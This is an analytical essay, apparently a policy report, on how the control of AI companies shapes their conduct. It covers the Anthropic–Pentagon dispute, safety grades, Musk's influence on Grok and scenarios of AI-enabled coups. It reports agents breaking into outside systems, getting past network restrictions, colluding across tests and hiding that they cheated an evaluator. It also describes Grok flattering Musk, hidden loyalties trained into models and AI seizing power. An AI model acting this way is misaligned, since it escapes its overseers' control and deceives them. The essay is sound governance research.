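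Critics of the essay worry more about accidents than about abuse. One compared building a powerful AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disasters. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, five independent projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one. One co-author replied that a good project might save the rest by finding a way to make AI safe or by proving that current methods are dangerous. If two projects out of five solve the problem, their systems may help contain the others, but if there is only one project, with a 40% chance of solving it, there is no other to fall back on if it fails. Which side is right depends on whether a safe AI can stop a dangerous one, and nobody has tested that.

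Other comments were about competence. One participant predicted that a single project would greatly slow progress, and believed this had happened to fusion research when it put most of its money into one type of reactor. Another replied that the materials and electronics needed for fusion did not exist yet. Slower progress could be an advantage if it left more time for safety research. A participant who wanted slower, safer development still opposed an American project in the near future because they expected Trump to put careless people in charge.

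The two sides later came closer together. One of the essay's authors had become more worried about racing, and wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. Both sides also thought a project's design mattered a great deal. One of Forethought's proposals is a public body that trains and tests the basic model, then shares it with several companies. Another keeps the companies separate but requires approval before they train a much more capable model. Either would give the government a veto over dangerous projects without making it the only supplier of AI.

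### Anthropic against the Department of Defense

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense and was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified government networks. The department demanded permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The defence department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for it.

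Anthropic's power in this dispute came from owning a model that the department wanted, and it used that power by refusing to sell on the department's terms. Like an ordinary customer, the department could buy from someone else, but the government could also make other companies stop using Claude in their work for the military. The lost $200 million contract itself mattered little, since it was about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that revenue was still growing fast.

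Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the law in her case, which defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

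The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. The ruling covers work for the Department of Defense but not for the rest of the federal government.

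The majority's reading could apply to many other companies, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive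 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

People who fear private power see the dispute as a company trying to dictate policy to an elected government. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) takes the ruling to mean that the military does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the government in court by citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI.

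Those who fear the state point to how the government responded when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that American companies would risk punishment for such refusals, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who asked the full court to hear the case.

Both camps have a point, because the dispute involved two separate decisions. The department had a strong claim to choose its own suppliers, and it could have ended the contract without calling Anthropic a security risk. Critics can also reasonably object that nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the military may use AI. Congress could settle that question by banning or expressly permitting the uses that Anthropic refused to allow, so that legislators would decide whether "all lawful use" includes them.

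Anthropic needed to be separate from the government to refuse, but it did not need founder control. Its founders gained their guaranteed majority of the general vote only in November, and a nonprofit or a widely held company could have set the same limits. If the department had trained its own model, soldiers and officials could still have objected to how it was used, but no supplier could have withheld it, and there might have been no public dispute for a court to judge.

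## Do AI companies under different kinds of control behave differently?

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was a single decision, so it shows little about how control usually affects conduct. Researchers have compared AI companies' legal structures with their records and graded the companies' safety practices. The answers AI models give are also evidence, because someone with enough power over a company can change them.

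### Three structures under the same financial pressure

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, law professor Lévesque (2026) examines whether a company's legal structure affects its conduct. Lévesque compares three companies that all promise to benefit humanity. Google is an ordinary for-profit company, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. OpenAI has changed form over the years, so its conduct can also be compared over time. Lévesque finds that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission.

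Lévesque attributes this to the cost of AI. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite fast-growing revenue, and a company in that position cannot easily defy its investors. *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque's announcement of the report, predicts that stock market listings will weaken the companies' missions further, though they also give activist shareholders and securities regulators new ways to hold companies to their promises.

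Three cases cannot show that structure makes no difference, since stronger structures might have held. The selection of cases is also biased, because a developer that turned investors away would have fallen behind, as the Allen Institute has, and would not count as a leading company today.

The report is also less informative about founders than about missions. Lévesque treats Google as the ordinary company, although Page and Brin control it. The comparison includes neither a widely held company, such as Microsoft, nor one whose founder runs it and holds most of the votes, such as Meta.

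People appointed to protect a mission have sometimes overruled investors. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a summary of a paper on OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the case of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it let a self-selecting group of directors guard the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

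The paper's other example is Altman's dismissal in 2023. Investors eventually prevailed both times, which fits Lévesque's finding. But a company without such directors would not have had the dispute, so structure affected conduct for a while.

### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI developers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the developers in six areas, using US letter grades from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points).

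| Company | Who controlled it in June 2026 | Overall score | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust could elect most directors | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | 0.65 | D | F |

The other four were the Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47), and France's Mistral (0.33).

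The three founder-controlled American companies had an average score of 1.33, and the other two averaged 2.47, which seems to count against founder control. But scores differed more within the founder-controlled group than between the two groups' averages. Google DeepMind scored 1.36 points more than xAI, while the averages differed by 1.14 points.

Meta and xAI also moved in opposite directions after the previous edition, published in winter 2025, although Zuckerberg and Musk stayed in control throughout. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework and noticed a change in its attitude to risk after it reshuffled its leadership. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, perhaps partly because, for the first time, it did not answer the institute's survey.

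The index partly grades companies on their structure. One of its governance indicators is whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety before profit, so Anthropic can gain points for having a trust even if the trust never acts. Leaving out the governance grades doesn't change the ranking. When the remaining letter grades are converted to points, Anthropic averages about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.5.

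The reviewers' findings on broken promises support Lévesque. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, though a different kind of body controls each company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it.

Those with formal control also seem to have little involvement in everyday decisions about releasing models. The reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group and that Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over deployment. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but it would have to overrule the people who normally decide.

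The grades are limited because the reviewers relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Mistral, which develops open-weight models, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

A company with a high grade can also act in ways that safety advocates dislike. The reviewers praised Anthropic's generally positive engagement with regulation, but Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises the company for quietly promoting a draft federal law that would make dangerous training very hard to stop. Under the draft, the government would have to prove to a court in Washington that there was an imminent risk, and any order would expire after 45 days. States would lose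 their power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

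OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average was 53%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60%. xAI had not signed.

Founder control does not predict these scores. Google and Meta, which are founder-controlled, scored in the top six, but so did Microsoft, which is widely held. Apple, also widely held, was at the bottom. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and date of signing fit the scores better. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, and early signatories tended to do better than late ones. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first signatories, so it had only about five months to publish anything that would count.

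Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero. A zero may mean only that a company kept its security arrangements private, which is sometimes sensible. Meta also gave away the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect.

### Who stopped work in 2026?

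Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, expects the real test of a company's public mission to come when pursuing that mission costs money, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Several companies faced such a test in 2026, when their AI systems attacked or broke into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI stopped the most work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in training got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Days later OpenAI shelved a new model,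 GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

OpenAI's directors could legally accept the cost of shelving a model, because on safety they may consider only the mission. But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and a senator opened an investigation in September. A chief executive who didn't answer to a foundation might have shelved the model too.

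Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so hiding the breaches would have been legally dangerous as well as embarrassing.

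Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Because he controls the company, shareholders could neither force nor prevent the delay. This is the kind of decision that defenders of founder control would hope for. But he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to make Meta look careful.

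Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it. It had also shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, but companies shelve products for commercial reasons too.

SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, six days before OpenAI announced its first training pause. In January 2026, government pressure had led the company to restrict a Grok feature that people were using to undress others, including minors, in photographs. It did so only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

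These responses are hard to rank because the companies faced different problems. OpenAI may have paused longest because it had the most serious known incident, and a company without a breach had less reason to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic also found some of their problems by looking for them, so a company that investigates less may appear safer.

Some of the caution came from the US government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at the government's request, and that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models. In December the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). When the government imposes the same limits on every company, differences in who controls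 them can affect their behavior less.

### How Musk's opinions reached Grok

The clearest evidence that a founder can shape what a model tells the public comes from Grok. In February 2025, users found that Grok 3's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation) included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had acted without approval and said Musk had played no part. If that is true, Musk did not have to give an order for an employee to try to protect him.

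In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Musk had often posted about the subject. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could check them.

Published prompts did not explain all of Grok's behavior. When xAI released Grok 4 that July, the programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Before answering, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the conflict. Willison found no instruction to do this. He suspected that Grok treated Musk's opinion as relevant because Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and added an instruction telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

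Musk also intervened in public. That same week, a user complained that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's main concerns.

*The New York Times* reported that exchange in September 2025 and tested several versions of Grok with 41 political questions from a survey organisation. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk could therefore change individual answers quickly, but he did not make Grok consistently share his views.

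An audit by Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, supports the same conclusion. In July 2025, Promptfoo tested Grok 4 and several competitors on 2,500 political statements. Grok was to the right of most of the others but still left of centre, and it was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model. However, a newer version still flattered Musk in November 2025, telling users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative questions.

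Musk could change Grok because he ran xAI, and a hired chief executive could have ordered the same changes. His voting control mattered afterwards, because directors who thought he was damaging the product could not have replaced him without his consent. Zuckerberg has comparable power over Meta's models, but there is no similar record of his opinions appearing in their answers.

### Gemini's images and China's censorship rules

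A model's answers can go badly wrong without a founder giving instructions. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Within days, Google stopped it from generating any images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without excluding cases where a range made no sense, and that the model had become more cautious than Google intended.

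Pichai, Alphabet's hired chief executive, called the results unacceptable. Brin said that Google had "definitely messed up", mainly by not testing thoroughly. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% the next Monday, cutting its market value by roughly $90 billion, and Google did not begin restoring the feature until August. Both Google and xAI corrected their models quickly after users embarrassed them publicly. Google's error came from a policy that many employees had worked on, while several of Grok's problems involved one man's opinions.

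In China the state has far more influence on models' political answers than any founder does. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while the OpenAI and Meta models refused less than 3%. Promptfoo tested DeepSeek's R1 on more sensitive subjects, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the model refused or gave a scripted official answer to about 85% of 1,360 prompts.

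Chinese developers have little choice about which questions their models refuse. Under a technical standard for generative AI, a model should refuse at least 95% of a test set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The standard is officially voluntary, but according to the Future of Life Institute, regulators use it to judge whether companies have obeyed binding rules. Regulators can fine a company that breaks those rules up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, or suspend its service.

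DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has voting control of the company, but that doesn't protect him from Chinese regulators. Outsiders had more freedom than he did. Because DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain it in February 2025 to answer questions that the original avoided.

### Do models share their makers' politics?

Maarten Buyl and colleagues tested this across many developers in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They asked fewer than 20 popular models to describe about 4,000 political figures, using prompts that didn't mention ideology. Each model then rated how positive or negative its own descriptions were. If one model describes human rights activists more positively than another does, that suggests their values differ.

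The researchers found that models from different parts of the world described these people differently, and that the same model's descriptions changed with the language used. They also found that American models differed significantly in how favourably they treated people associated with progressive values. In the first version of the study, from 2024, Google's Gemini was especially favourable to people linked with equality and multiculturalism.

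The title claims more than the method can show. The researchers measured the models' descriptions, not the opinions of the people who built them. Models may differ because their developers used different training texts or hired different people to rate answers, without anyone choosing a political slant.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. Republicans and Democrats both saw most of the answers as leaning left. Participants saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which ranked lowest. xAI's models ranked second, even though Musk had promised an alternative to what he considered left-wing AI.

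Google's models looked unusually progressive in one study and closest to neutral in another. The studies used different versions of the models, and a model can describe civil rights leaders warmly yet give cautious answers about tax policy. We are therefore unlikely to learn much about who controls a company from a single figure for its "bias".

In November 2025, Anthropic gave models pairs of requests that took opposite sides of a political issue and checked whether they helped equally well with both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Founder-controlled companies had both the highest and lowest scores. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the judge, so its own score deserves some suspicion, but it had no obvious reason to favour Google and xAI.

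Training choices can give a model a political slant. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 24 models 11 political tests and found that most of those tuned for conversation came out left of centre. Models without that tuning showed no clear leaning, though their answers were often too incoherent to interpret. He then used modest amounts of text to retrain one model into left-wing, right-wing and centrist versions. A controlling founder could easily do the same. But companies under very different control have ended up with a similar slant, so most of it probably comes from practices they share.

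### Why the comparison remains weak

The safety ranking includes only five American companies, and a pattern among five can easily arise by chance. If control had no effect and every order were equally likely, the two companies without founder control would still take the top two places one time in ten. The result also depends on how we classify Anthropic. If we count it as founder-controlled, as it has been in the general vote since November, OpenAI is the only company without founder control, and it would finish second or better by chance two times in five.

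Age is one alternative explanation. Musk started xAI in 2023, nine years after Google bought DeepMind. A young company trying to catch up may publish and test less under any kind of control, and it may improve as it grows.

The effects of founders' beliefs are hard to separate from the effects of company structure. Anthropic's founders, who gave a trust power over their board, might have tested their models carefully without one. If careful founders are more likely to accept outside checks, companies with those checks will tend to behave better even if the checks have no effect. Similarly, Grok's behavior could reflect Musk's politics as well as his control of the company as its founder.

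Customers also affect how AI companies behave. Anthropic sells much of its AI to businesses, which want a predictable supplier and may ask for evidence of testing. Grok serves users of a social network, where provocative answers attract attention. Meta's models have also reached people mainly through social media, so its lower safety grade may be partly due to its line of business.

Laws and government contracts change what companies do from one year to the next. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality, which gave every American developer that wanted government work a reason to adjust its models. States have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans. The more such rules cover, the less a comparison of companies' safety frameworks can show about how control affects their behavior.

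Comparing Anthropic before and after its founders gained more votes holds the company and its founders constant, but other things changed at about the same time. Anthropic gained public shareholders at the same moment, had signed the White House Accord only weeks earlier, and soon afterwards reached the deadline for hiring outside auditors. If its conduct changes in 2027, the founders' extra votes or any of these other events could be the cause.

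## Would very capable AI weaken the checks on whoever controls it?

Every company in that comparison, like every government, still depends on people who can refuse to do what its leaders want. Researchers can leave, officials can leak documents, and soldiers can ignore an order. If AI could do these people's work, whoever controlled it could manage without them. In the worst case, a few people might use it to take over a country.

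### Why leaders need people who could refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out. Yoon had legal command of the army, but too few soldiers would do what he wanted. Many held back, and 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. Yoon gave way within about six hours.

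*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader could do without soldiers and civil servants by using future AI systems that outperform human experts in fields such as strategy, administration and cyber operations. No AI system today could replace an army or a civil service.

The checks would start to weaken as AI replaced human staff, which could happen gradually and for ordinary reasons such as cost. In a ministry of 10,000 officials, any of them might object to an illegal order, and each has a different conscience and different things to lose. If the ministry replaces them with 10,000 copies of one AI model, the copies will probably all refuse or all comply. Whoever decides what the model refuses therefore decides in advance whether the whole ministry obeys.

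A leader with enough authority could openly demand AI systems that obey him before they obey the law. Someone without that authority might secretly train a model to favour him, so that it behaved normally until it had a chance to help him. If AI systems then helped to build their successors, they might build the same loyalty into them. Users quickly found Grok's instruction to protect Musk because it was a sentence in the system prompt, but training can change a model's behaviour without leaving any such sentence to find.

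Finally, a few insiders might have sole access to the most capable models. They could use these models to plan, persuade and gather information while everyone else, including the people responsible for stopping them, had weaker systems. More than the other steps, this one depends on what happens inside AI companies before they release a model.

### Models that only the company can use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Delaying a release can be prudent because it leaves time for testing. But shelving a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not determine whether people inside the company may keep using the model.

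A company can give an unreleased model to its whole staff, to selected teams or to a few leaders. In the narrowest case that Stix and colleagues consider, only the chief executive has access. Restricting access makes theft and leaks less likely, but leaves fewer people who might notice an abuse. The internal version may also have weaker safeguards, because researchers sometimes need a model that does not refuse requests. An employee who could write its system prompt might tell it to put his own interests first.

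If a company used such a model to speed up its own research, it could pull away from its rivals. Suppose better methods normally make AI three times as efficient every year, so that the same performance takes a third of the computation. Stix and colleagues imagine a company whose internal AI makes it nine times as efficient every year instead. The company would make a normal year's improvement in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3.

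Its lead would then grow by a year for every year that its rivals stayed at the normal rate. A company that started six months ahead would be eighteen months ahead a year later, because its methods would have improved ninefold and its rivals' methods only threefold.

The example assumes that progress stays this fast, but it may slow down. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and rivals with their own AI researchers would speed up too. But if progress came mainly from better software, outsiders who look for new data centres or large chip purchases might see nothing unusual.

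Stix and colleagues expect companies to sell less of their best AI as using it themselves becomes more valuable. But the need for revenue gives companies a reason to keep selling. Anthropic could not have paid for its computing power if it had kept Claude to itself. A company with another large source of income, such as Google or Meta, could afford to hold a model back for longer.

### A founder, a nonprofit board and a head of government

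These three start with different kinds of power, so each would need something different to take control of a country.

| | What they start with | What they would still need | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with voting control | Command of the company and the power to replace its directors | Armed force, or a government that depends on the company | Staff, suppliers, rivals, courts and police |
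| Nonprofit board | Legal authority over the company's leaders | Agreement among the directors, day-to-day control of the models, and armed force | Dissenting directors, executives, staff and an attorney general |
| Head of government | Command of the army, police and intelligence services | The best models, and officials who obey or AI that replaces them | Legislators, courts, voters, suppliers, and officials who refuse |

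A founder gets sole access to a model by running the company, not by holding votes, so a chief executive without voting control, such as Altman or Nadella, could have it too. Voting control matters once somebody discovers that access, because Microsoft's board could then dismiss Nadella, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk could overrule their boards.

A dismissed chief executive also has to lose control of the accounts that give instructions to the company's AI systems, or the systems may keep following his instructions. Directors need to know in advance who can cut off his access, and that person must be willing to do it. At Anthropic, the trust's directors would need such a person as well as enough votes to dismiss the chief executive.

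A nonprofit board is the least likely of the three to seize power itself, because several people would have to agree, and most of them do not work at the company or have daily control of its models. The greater danger is that the board fails to stop the chief executive from doing so.

AI could make such a board weaker or stronger. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI succeeded because the company was worth little without its staff. If AI had done most of the work, the staff's threat to leave would have mattered much less. The board could then have held out if the systems had taken instructions from whoever the directors appointed. If the systems had obeyed Altman personally, he might not have needed the staff to get his job back.

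A head of government starts with the most power. A president already commands soldiers and police and needs only to overcome those who would refuse an illegal order, while a founder would first have to obtain armed force or make a government depend on him. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense showed that an AI supplier can also refuse a government's demands, though the government may find another supplier. Under a single national project, no separate supplier could refuse.

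Democratic leaders face more formal checks than founders do, but these checks depend on people too. A court relies on officials to carry out its orders, including arrests. If AI systems loyal to the president replaced those officials, the court's rulings against him could have little effect.

A founder and a head of government could also work together, with the founder supplying the models and the head of government supplying the force. Each could then help the other get around one of the main obstacles they would face alone.

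### Obstacles to a takeover

For now, people with weapons can overpower any AI company. Police can enter a data centre, and an electricity company can cut off its power. Physical force does not protect a country from the person who commands it, but these measures are good protection against a founder as long as the government can function without his products. Stix and colleagues worry that governments will come to rely on private AI for critical work, which would give its owners political power even if nobody planned it.

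Suppliers are another check, but a less reliable one. Anthropic's suppliers could cut off much of its computing power if they discovered an abuse and their contracts allowed it. Google and SpaceX have large data centres of their own. They still need to buy equipment, but their installed chips would keep working if deliveries stopped. A supplier could therefore do more to hinder a plan that took years than one that took weeks.

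Rivals with similar systems could help a government detect an attack or defend itself. This is a strong objection to the takeover scenario today, while no company is far ahead. The objection would weaken if one company's lead grew as in the example above. Rivals would also do little to check a head of government who had the authority to order them to cooperate.

The plotter would also have to trust the AI. According to a comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups*, someone who used AI to seize power could not easily have people oversee the AI at the same time. Misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, could then take power for themselves.

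A leader who used AI to seize power might be unable to control it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between tests that should have been separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Musk's failure to make Grok consistently share his views also suggests that developers cannot yet produce a perfectly loyal model. These problems might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the AI could end up ruling instead of the leader or anyone the public had chosen.

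If researchers learn to make AI reliably follow its developers' instructions, AI will pose less danger on its own but will be more useful to someone plotting to seize power. A model's refusals to its own developer would then matter more. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models not to help anyone seize power, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the most capable systems.

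### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to check an AI system from the authority to stop it. By their definition, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to change the outcome, and are held accountable if they fail to act. The researchers ask for a named person, a date, a number that others can verify, and evidence that someone has used or tested the authority to stop the system.

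Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to gain from more such reviews. They also admit that none of the theories they draw on proves their proposals would work. Their test is still useful here because several well-known safeguards let someone raise an alarm but not stop anything.

Timing also matters. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. At the ninefold rate in Stix and colleagues' example, those two months would contain four months of normal progress.

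### Staff

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed one published version of the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,200. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause. They also did not threaten to stop working.

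Many of the companies' leaders signed the letter, so it was hardly a revolt against them. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and four of Anthropic's seven founders (Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah). Those four are now enough to direct the Class F share that decides Anthropic's general vote. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment.

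The signatories also disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' test, the letter is a warning, because signing it gave nobody the authority to stop anything.

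Employees can do more if enough of them refuse to work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. Page and Brin had voting control in 2018, so employees could influence a founder-controlled company in a way its outside shareholders could not.

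Employees can therefore stop a decision through mass refusal, even though they have no formal authority to do so. This works only if many of them know about the decision and the company cannot easily replace them. An unreleased model that only a few leaders can use would make employees less likely to know, and automated research would make them easier to replace. Employees who want a say over how leaders use such systems may have more bargaining power now than they will later.

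An employee who cannot organise a refusal can still report a danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

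The law covers internal deployment, so it is more relevant here than rules that apply only once a model is released. But it doesn't empower the employee or the state office that receives the summaries to switch off a model. It also defines a catastrophic risk mainly by physical and financial harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An executive's quiet use of AI to gain political influence might not meet that definition until it was too late to stop it.

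### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised the same. These evaluators might learn about internal deployment months before the public. They could still miss a secret project if their access excludes it, since most employees would not know about such a project either.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare these evaluators with bank supervisors, as Anthropic itself did, and find three differences. The bank does not choose whether to keep paying its supervisor. The supervisor can follow a question with a warning and then an order, and the bank knows this beforehand. The supervisor can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. The companies have promised their evaluators access, but none has said who outside the company could stop anything.

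An evaluator's report could still help someone who has the power to halt a release. At OpenAI, for example, the Foundation's safety committee has that power, but it needs to hear about problems from someone independent of management. The committee's power may not cover a model that the company only uses internally.

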